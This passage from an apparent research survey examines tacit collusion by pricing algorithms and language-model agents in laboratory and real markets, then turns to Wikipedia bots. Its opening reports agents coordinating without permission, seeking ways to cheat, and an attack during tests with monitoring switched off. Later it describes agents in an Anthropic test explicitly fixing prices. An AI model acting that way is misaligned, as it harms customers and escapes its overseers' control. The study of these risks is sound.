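These incidents do not show how often deployed agents fail. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack and was using models with weakened refusals. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group worsened their behaviour. It is also unclear whether the behaviour was rare. Agents from two developers coordinated without permission within a few months, which suggests that testers had missed this behaviour partly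 because they were examining agents one at a time.

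## Pricing algorithms in laboratory markets

When sellers in a simulated market let software set their prices, prices can settle far above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, even though the sellers have made no agreement and exchanged no messages. Economists call this collective failure tacit collusion, and it needs no rare trigger. It is one of the best failures for comparing laboratory and real markets, because economists can calculate the competitive price and records show what sellers in real markets charged.

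### The standard market

In Bertrand competition, named after a 19th-century French mathematician, sellers choose their prices simultaneously and customers then decide what to buy. Most of the experiments below use one version of this market. Each of n sellers offers a similar product that costs 1 to supply. Seller i charges p_i and sells

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/μ) / [1 + Σ e^((2 − p_j)/μ)],

where the sum covers all n sellers and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The number μ, usually 0.25, measures how much customers' tastes differ. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would buy the cheapest product. The seller's profit is (p_i − 1)q_i.

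The competitive benchmark is the price at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives p = 1 + μ/(1 − q), where q is each seller's sales. The monopoly benchmark is the price that one owner of all the products would choose, p = 1 + μ/(1 − nq). It is higher because a customer who stops buying one of the owner's products may buy another.

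With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93, according to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Researchers locate a market between the two benchmarks with the collusion index,

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN),

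where π is the average profit per seller, πN the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. Lee's benchmarks are πN = 0.0815 and πM = 0.2011. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 0.706 between them in each round, or 0.1765 each, so

Δ = (0.1765 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815) = 0.79.

They captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. However, a low index doesn't always mean low prices. Four copies of GPT-5 nano scored −0.15 because their average price was 2.62, which was higher than a cartel would charge and so high that many customers bought nothing.

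### Why a seller might not cut its price

When prices are high, a seller can earn more in a single round by undercutting the others. If three of Lee's four sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth drops its price to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's profit falls to 0.08.

Repetition changes this because rivals can retaliate. Suppose every seller charges the monopoly price until someone notices a cut, after which all of them charge the competitive price for good. Let πC be a seller's profit while high prices last and πD its profit in the round when it undercuts. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, and ρ the chance that rivals notice the cut. The cheater gains πD − πC once and risks losing πC − πN in every later round. Keeping the high price pays at least as well if

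δ ≥ (πD − πC) / [(πD − πC) + ρ(πC − πN)].

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition for two sellers. For the price cut above, δ must be at least 0.54 if the rival always notices, 0.70 if it notices half the time and 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. Collusion therefore depends on patience and on information about rivals' prices. It also becomes harder with more sellers, because an undercutter can take customers from more rivals. Against the most profitable cut, with perfect information, the minimum δ is about 0.39 for two sellers, 0.56 for four and 0.62 for five.

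By this measure, almost any business counts as patient if it reprices often. A firm that reprices daily and discounts income by 20% a year has a δ of 0.9995 from one day to the next.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can discover such strategies without instructions to collude. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action is likely to be in each situation. A program could choose among 15 prices and remembered the two prices from the previous round, which gave 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After every round it updated one entry:

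new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation),

where α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The program usually charged the price with the highest entry but sometimes tried a random one, less and less often as time passed.

Across a wide range of settings, pairs of programs ended with a Δ of 0.70 to 0.90. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, Δ averaged 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the original cut unprofitable.

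At the midpoint of the settings, the pricing programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds before their strategies settled, equivalent to about 2,300 years of daily repricing, 97 years of hourly repricing or 19 months of repricing every minute. A shop repricing every minute would also see few sales at each price, whereas the simulated programs learned exactly how much they had sold.

Profits begin to rise well before learning is complete, and a firm could shorten the wait further by training its program in a simulator before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, apparently because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but a tenth is still about 85,000 rounds, or nearly ten years of hourly repricing. Collusion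 also weakened when one seller entered and left the market at random. Δ dropped below 0.60, even though the seller stayed for at least 1,000 rounds on average.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

Critics object that some of these high prices are mistakes. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting would be profitable, so it keeps charging a high price even without a threat of retaliation. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that insufficient exploration can produce outcomes that look collusive. Customers pay the same whether the high price comes from a mistake or from collusion, but a mistake should disappear with more learning or when a more capable rival exploits it. A short experiment would then exaggerate a problem that fades in deployment.

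Calvano and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested programs that could not remember past prices, and others that cared only about the current round. Neither kind can sustain collusion through threats, and both priced close to the competitive level. In the main experiment, both programs responded optimally to each other in only about half the sessions, but their average loss from imperfect choices was just 0.2%. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, answers a critique by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. It attributes the difference in results to how the programs explore, and argues that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. The retaliation in the 2020 experiments is good evidence for this, though only for programs with an enormous amount of practice.

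### Language models need no practice

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the same two-seller market. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of history and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks of hourly repricing. Language models already contain a good deal of information about markets, so they don't need the centuries of practice that made Q-learning look like a remote danger.

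Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and another stated that lowering the price usually increases sales. Both produced high prices, but profits under the first prompt were close to the monopoly level. A variant of the second prompt added that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. This should weaken collusion, but the average price barely changed (1.685 against 1.689). When Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was about 1.79, roughly 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

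The degree of collusion also depends on the model. Garra ran the same two prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between them, but much weaker collusion. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues suggest that agents keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, they restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, so such text does influence pricing, but only slightly.

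In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. Under the more collusive prompt, an agent matched about 10% of a rival's price change in the next round, and its prices were sticky enough that it would eventually match about 20% of a permanent cut. If that estimate holds for large cuts, a seller could cut its price from 1.90 to 1.66 and earn about 14% more indefinitely. Consistent with this, when Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts in another experiment, the one that charged less earned more.

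This again raises the objection about insufficient exploration. The Q-learning programs had tried undercutting thousands of times and learned that it was unprofitable, whereas the language models may not have explored enough to find that undercutting would have increased their profits. In deployment, an owner who noticed the missed profit could change the prompt, and the high prices might not last.

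### Unequal sellers and larger markets

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same algorithm and the same goal. Keppo and colleagues varied both, mainly using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts set the discount factor δ to 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

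The paper measures every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the increases in the last column are recalculated against the competitive price for the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase | Increase over the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
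| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% | +22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | +10% |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | +7% | +7% |
| One 32B model, one 14B model | 1.78 | +21% | +21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | +2% | +2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | +8% | +8% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | +36% | +46% |
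| Four patient | 1.63 | +11% | +23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | +3% | +15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ in patience, data or type of algorithm, and when there are many sellers. Differences in model size did not have this effect. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it, although the pair took more than twice as long to collude as two large models did.

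The number of sellers affected prices less than the reported percentages suggest. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three. Four sellers still charged about 40% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the 1.51 in the table is the average of the lowest price on offer in the final round, so typical prices were probably higher.

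Impatience can't explain the decline either, since a δ of 0.95 is far above the 0.62 that five sellers need. The sellers seem to have had trouble finding a common price. The agents' written reasoning became more cautious as the market grew, and in the five-seller market it included concerns about rivals undercutting them.

### Eleven mixtures of four models

Lee tested a different kind of variety by running four sellers on the cheapest current models from four vendors (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. All the sellers had the same goal and saw the same 20 rounds of prices. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds.

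| Market | Δ | Average Δ of its models' own markets | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
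| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models largely stopped adjusting them. Prices therefore tended to settle at a high level in markets with two Gemini agents, while DeepSeek agents, which undercut more readily, pulled Claude's price down before it settled. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price settled at the opening price of 3.00, and the agents described this costly mistake as stable cooperation.

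Variety may still affect pricing. The most varied market in the study, with one of each model, scored 0.02, far below the 0.40 expected from its members, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. It was the only market whose difference from expectation remained statistically significant under any of Lee's corrections for testing several mixtures. It is also the closest to a deployed market in which sellers buy tools from different vendors.

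Retaliation was again weak. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18% of the time. In the 150-round markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent gap gave DeepSeek a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare every mixture with two patient agents, the more collusive of their two uniform pairs. Lee compares a mixture with the average of its members' own markets. By Lee's standard, unequal patience had almost no effect in the DeepSeek experiments. Two patient agents charged 1.80 and two myopic ones charged 1.47, which average to 1.64, and the mixed pair charged 1.62. Its price was below the patient pair's because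 a myopic seller had replaced a patient one. Unequal data cannot be checked this way because the study had no pair in which both sellers lacked their rival's prices.

In a smaller check with GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition, Keppo and colleagues got results closer to Lee's than to their own main finding. Two patient agents charged 2.31, two myopic agents 1.05 and a mixed pair 2.00. The mixed price is well above 1.68, the midpoint of the other two, and even above the monopoly price of 1.93. If both sellers charged the average price, moving from two patient agents to the mixed pair would have raised Δ from about 0.14 to 0.96, because 2.31 is far enough above the monopoly price to reduce profits. Unequal patience therefore weakened collusion as measured by price in this check, although on that assumption it made collusion nearly perfect as measured by profit.

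The studies also varied different factors. Keppo and colleagues changed goals and information, which should matter under the theory, while Lee kept both fixed and changed the model. Their results agree on the closest comparison, where pairing a large model with a small one barely lowered prices. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied sellers that choose quantities rather than prices, also found that pairs running models from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

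The studies also agree that erratic sellers can keep a market from settling. In one, a Q-learning program kept its language-model rival from settling on a high price. In Lee's, only 11 of 100 runs with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. But instability didn't always mean low prices, since the market of two Gemini and two GPT agents averaged 2.06.

Other design differences could matter, though neither study isolates them. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model with 100 rounds of history, while Lee's agents did little or no reasoning and saw 20 rounds. Lee also let every run finish, because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late price changes. The two studies leave unclear how the number of sellers affects collusion. Four DeepSeek-R1 agents took 542 rounds to reach similar prices, whereas four Claude agents usually agreed on a price within 15 rounds.

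The tested difference in patience is also larger than most real differences between firms. An agent with a δ of 0 ignores everything after the current round, whereas two firms that discount the future by 5% and 20% a year would both have a daily δ above 0.999. Unequal patience will matter in deployment mainly if owners give their agents short-term targets, such as today's revenue.

Instructions can also suppress collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid colluding, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them, and that adding an active competitor that entered at random worked better. Sellers have little reason to add such a warning, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had.

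### When sellers can talk

In all these experiments, sellers could communicate only through their prices and sales. Anthropic instead gave three to eight agents in a Bertrand game a private channel and told each to maximise its own profit. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, which is ordinary price-fixing rather than tacit collusion. This suggests that the difficulty five sellers without such a channel had in finding a common price may disappear when agents can send messages, as many deployed agents can.

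When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices in a fully competitive market, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost these prices were.

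## Pricing algorithms in real markets

Real markets produce detailed price records, but researchers can seldom see the code that set the prices. A price rise after sellers adopt pricing software has at least four possible explanations. The programs may have learned that undercutting is unprofitable, as some do in the laboratory. Competitors may share a vendor that pools their private data or recommends prices that suit them all. Fixed rules, such as matching every price cut, can make undercutting pointless without any learning. Or the software may forecast demand better, which raises prices when demand is strong and lowers them when it is weak, even if sellers compete as much as before.

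### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. The first version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses minute-by-minute prices from 16,027 stations. The average margin, calculated as the pump price minus sales tax and the regional wholesale price, was 7.9 cents a litre.

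The data don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour. In the first version they tracked how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. For each measure and each candidate week τ, they fitted

y_t = α + βD_t(τ) + γX_t + ε_t,

where y_t is the measure in week t, D_t(τ) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on, X_t is the price of crude oil and ε_t is random variation. The coefficient β is the size of the jump. The most likely break is the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a jump. A single break could have many causes, so a station counted as an adopter only if at least two measures broke within a few weeks of each other. Most breaks came in mid-2017, when vendors were introducing the software in Germany, which is good evidence that the test detects adoption.

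A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead, because better-managed stations may be more likely to adopt. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects adoption and should affect margins only through it. Their instrument was adoption by the brand's headquarters, which can subsidise the software and train station staff. They could not observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had apparently adopted as a proxy. In essence, the method divides the difference in margins between brands by the difference in adoption. It fails if adopting brands changed something else at the same time, such as a brand-wide pricing policy.

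Misclassifying stations can also distort the result. If the test labels 10% of non-adopters as adopters and misses 10% of adopters, regardless of brand, the measured difference in adoption shrinks to 80% of the true one. Dividing by this smaller difference makes the estimated effect 25% too large, although errors of this kind can't produce an effect where none exists.

According to the published abstract, margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, in markets with two or three stations, only if all of them adopted pricing algorithms. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, give figures for the version accepted for publication. These differ from the often-quoted 9% and 28% in the first version and from the figures in a second draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021).

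| Version | Test for adoption | Stations classed as adopters | Average rise in margin | Rise where all local rivals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, September 2020 | Two of three measures break within eight weeks | About 30% | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| Assad and colleagues, January 2021 | Two of three measures break within four weeks | About 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
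| Accepted version, from Clark and Ershov | Two of four measures break within four weeks | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The accepted version dropped the size of price changes from the test and added responses to oil-price shocks and local weather. The percentages changed considerably with the test while the pattern stayed the same, so the pattern deserves more confidence. The last column is probably based on few markets. If neighbours adopted independently, a 20% adoption rate would put the software at both stations in only 4% of Germany's 1,307 two-station postcodes, or about 50 markets. In the 2021 draft, the 38% rise amounts to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

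Better forecasting alone should also have raised margins at stations with no local rival, but the researchers found no significant rise there. However, they defined a local market as a postcode, and at least half of the stations counted as having no rival had a competitor within five kilometres. This probably reduced the measured difference between the two groups rather than creating it.

### A year's delay

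According to both drafts, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. A six-month field trial would therefore have shown no harm. Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted version gives no figure for the delay.

Hourly repricing gives 8,760 rounds a year, about 1% of what Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs needed on average. Commercial software has a head start because vendors first train it on historical data. But the GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments reached high prices within 300 rounds, so the delay in Germany is a poor guide to how long language-model agents would take.

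Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned to collude. Where every station had adopted one, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the 2021 draft, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

This resembles the retaliation in laboratory markets, but a fixed rule to match every price cut would produce much the same pattern. Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015, before the software spread. The delay is also inconclusive evidence of learning, because station owners can change the software's goals or set a minimum price, and may have done so as they came to trust it. The study is strong evidence that software can soften competition between neighbouring stations, but weaker evidence that the programs learned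 to do this by themselves.

The rules of this market have since changed. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre around the 1 April 2026 pricing reform, although diesel margins showed no significant change. The study covers only 28 days around the reform, and the effect was already fading. The rise was still larger than the one associated with pricing software, so an estimate from 2017 and 2018 may not hold under the present rules.

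### Sellers on the internet

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studied repricing tools, which automatically change an online seller's price in response to competitors. At first, sellers that adopted these tools cut their prices by 16.9% on average, and market prices fell by 9.7%.

Vendors then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to encourage competitors to follow. For products with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting one eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. If both averages applied to the same product, they would almost cancel out (0.903 × 1.114 ≈ 1.01). A study that ended before resetting appeared would have recorded only the price cuts. Resetting was still fairly rare in Musolff's data, but his model implies that prices could rise significantly if it spread.

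Differences in speed can also raise prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) tracked online retailers' prices for allergy medicines. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report that two of the five largest retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. The daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest one.

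A retailer that reprices weekly gains little from a price cut if a faster rival will undercut it within the hour. It therefore keeps its price high, and the faster retailer can charge slightly less and still earn a good profit. Prices stay high without either retailer threatening retaliation or giving up short-term profit. Brown and MacKay's model implies that these differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5%, compared with a hypothetical market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously.

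Companies that use the same pricing vendor can still reprice at different speeds. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown noted that one vendor sold repricing within 90 seconds for $249 a month and hourly repricing for $79.

Simple pricing rules can also fail without any learning. Brown and MacKay recount a 2011 case in which one Amazon bookseller set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the price of a book about flies reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, that would take about 52 rounds. Neither rule would have caused trouble against a seller with a fixed price.

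Most online sellers' pricing tools still appear to follow rules of this sort. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as far more common in e-commerce than tools that learn, though 27% of repricing companies said their tools learn in a survey cited in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025). According to The Sling, repricing tools on Amazon show no obvious sign of sharing private data, yet their vendors advertise that the tools avoid price wars.

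Language models could influence such markets by choosing the pricing rules. In a laboratory experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, people and models each designed a rule on a dashboard like those sold to Amazon sellers. Models that reason before answering often chose to match their competitor's price, and their markets had substantially higher prices than those of people. Models without this ability more often chose to undercut, and prices stayed low. A seller could therefore get a collusive rule from a language model even if no language model sets the daily prices.

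*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents evidence from Amazon that prices may be lower when algorithms choose advertising bids as well as prices, especially where customers find it hard to search. The standard laboratory market has no advertising, so it can't show this effect.

In a pending lawsuit filed in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon used a secret algorithm to exploit other sellers' price-matching rules. The algorithm allegedly identified products whose prices competitors tended to match, raised those prices and kept them high once the competitors followed. Amazon rejects the allegations, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*.

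### Rents and shared data

Many large American landlords set rents with software from RealPage, whose products have drawn on private data from competing landlords. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated that nearly a quarter of rentals in apartment buildings used a RealPage algorithm. Software shared by so many competitors could coordinate their rents without separate programs each learning to collude.

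Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate coordination from better forecasting. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software, then combined this with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. Adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings during the recession of 2008 to 2010, then charged more and filled fewer during the recovery. Coordination wouldn't explain lower rents in a recession, so the software evidently helped landlords respond to demand.

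Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods to look for coordination among landlords who used pricing software. Where more competitors used the same software, adopters charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Better forecasts alone should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Because a shared rise in adopters' costs could also explain the pattern, the researchers estimated how renters choose between buildings and tested whether independent or joint profit maximisation by landlords fitted the data better. Before 2017, when two products with separate owners dominated the market, the data favoured joint profit maximisation among users of each product. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products.

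RealPage bought the competing product in December 2017. The test of full coordination among the combined group of users was inconclusive, perhaps because the company hadn't yet integrated the two systems. Common ownership of the software apparently did not produce clear coordination straight away.

Estimates of the cost to renters vary widely. Calder-Wang and Kim's paper estimates an extra charge of $25 per apartment a month across about 4.2 million apartments, but their slides from the same month give $53. The White House economists estimated $70, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. RealPage told Bisnow that the White House estimate wrongly assumed that all property managers coordinate rents.

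Shared data doesn't necessarily raise prices. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that sharing data can intensify competition, because landlords who know current occupancy compete under actual conditions instead of average ones. They also argue that landlords with nearly full buildings gain little from colluding, since they have few apartments to offer renters who leave a competitor. Both results are theoretical. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to test whether better information alone could explain the rents charged by RealPage's users.

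The courts have not settled the question. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025, with no damages or admission of wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) summarises the terms. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents or train its models on data from active leases. According to ProPublica, it must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

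A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Greystar, a landlord that manages over 820,000 apartments, settled separately, according to Courthouse News. The settlements don't resolve whether RealPage's software raised rents illegally. They deal mainly with shared data and built-in features, so a program that learned from public rents not to undercut competitors might still comply.

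### Managers who can overrule the software

In most laboratory markets, nobody can reject the price a program chooses, but in hotels a manager often can. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies software that recommends room prices to human managers. The managers struggled to act on the number of recommendations they received, so old prices stayed in place when the software would have changed them.

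Designers can also build the software to account for this reluctance. If a manager ignores small changes, the software may get closer to its target price by recommending an exaggerated one. Garcia and colleagues conclude that recommendations become biased and that managers end up with worse prices than under full automation. The recommended prices are then a poor guide to what customers pay, and even to what the software would charge by itself.

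At other companies, the software's price takes effect unless somebody steps in. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied such a system in two large field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. If a manager is too busy to act, the old price stays in place at the hotel, while the new one takes effect at Zalando. Human oversight can therefore slow an algorithm down in one business and barely affect it in another.

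Normann and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether people would use a collusive algorithm, which they offered to human sellers competing in pairs. When paired with a copy of itself, the algorithm charged the monopoly price of 4. If a competitor undercut it, it charged 1 in the next round. A seller who undercut gained 60 points immediately but lost 90 in the next round, which had a 95% chance of taking place. People kept undercutting even though it lost them points on average. By the last of five games, prices were lower in groups that could use the algorithm than in groups without it. This was true whether people could override individual prices or only choose at the start of each game whether to hand over control.

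A laboratory market without people may therefore overstate collusion. This may apply less to German petrol stations, where vendors say a large majority of customers let the software run without intervention.

### Laboratory and field compared

| Feature | Laboratory | Real markets | Does the field support the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Collusion usually weakens as sellers are added | Petrol margins rose in markets of two or three stations; resetting raised online prices with fewer than six serious competitors | Broadly, though no study compares the full range of market sizes |
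| Mixed software | Unfamiliar or different algorithms often coordinate less, but mixing language models had little average effect | Petrol margins didn't rise if one local rival lacked the software; users of different rental products showed no clear coordination | Partly |
| Shared vendors | Copies of one model often collude without pooling private data | Users of the same rental software appear to coordinate, but also share data | Unclear, because the two causes occur together |
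| Human override | Usually absent | Common in hotels, reportedly rare at petrol stations | The standard experiments don't test it |
| Speed | All sellers usually reprice together | Some online retailers reprice within an hour and others weekly | No, unequal speed can raise prices without collusion |
| Observability | Sellers usually see all recent prices | German petrol prices are public; landlords received private data through a vendor | Too few comparisons with markets where prices are hard to see |

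Evidence from real markets supports the prediction that pricing software can raise prices where there are few sellers and all of them use it. Adopting the software doesn't always raise prices, though, since online prices fell at first. That fall doesn't prove that the online markets became fully competitive, because field studies compare prices with what sellers charged before or what similar sellers charge, while laboratory studies compare them with a calculated competitive level. Software can reduce prices that people had set too high and still leave them above the competitive level.

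This also makes the sizes of the effects hard to compare. In the standard laboratory market with two sellers, the margin is 0.47 under competition and 0.93 under monopoly, so a 40% rise from the competitive margin would close about 41% of the gap. The 41% figure would apply to German petrol stations only if their margins started at the competitive level and their customers behaved like those in the simulation, and there is little reason to believe either.

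Field studies can't yet test the most distinctive laboratory result, that programs learn to punish undercutting without anyone telling them to. Calvano and colleagues could force a program to cut its price and watch the response. Outside researchers can't force a petrol station to cut its price, and they don't know whether neighbouring stations use the same software. The field studies of petrol, rents and allergy medicines also don't cover agents built on language models, which can collude sooner and may send one another messages.

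Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test how commercial pricing programs respond to simulated price cuts before sellers use them. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that authorities could audit or subpoena the algorithms after finding suspicious prices. If researchers had access to the same program in simulation and in the market, they could check whether it retaliates against simulated price cuts, then compare its simulated prices with those customers paid.

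## Long-running bots on Wikipedia and social media

Wikipedia's editing bots are far easier to inspect than commercial pricing programs, because every edit they make is public and each account lists its operator. Most are scripts that follow fixed rules to do repetitive work such as undoing vandalism, checking spelling or repairing links. The first appeared in 2002, and by 2014 bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions. They are much simpler than agents built on language models, but they have worked alongside one another for more than twenty years, under many separate owners.

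### How a bot gets permission

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot's owner to get approval for each task. The owner files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, and anyone may comment. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee that has existed in some form since 2004, usually allows a short supervised trial before it decides. The owner has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that editors agree the task should be done.

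Supervision continues after approval. Bots should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute, a completely new task usually needs a new request, and the owner must repair any damage. Any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. Other large editions have similar systems, and many small ones share a stricter global process.

### Ten years of reverts

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) used reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, to measure disagreement between bots. It covered every edit in 13 language editions from January 2001 to 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. For each version of each article, the researchers calculated a hash, a short code that is for practical purposes unique to a text. When a new version's hash matched an older one's, they counted the edit as a revert of whoever had made the first change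 after the older version. They identified 1,549 bots, merged those with the same owner and ignored cases where a bot undid its own work.

Over ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times. The bot average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. These differences mostly reflect how much each group edited. Bots edit far more than people do, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The gap between the German and Portuguese editions also disappeared after adjustment for how much the bots edited.

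Bots and people differed more in the timing of their reverts. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted years. Reverts between people had gaps that clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Bots work through articles systematically and are limited in how fast they can edit, whereas people can get live alerts about pages they watch.

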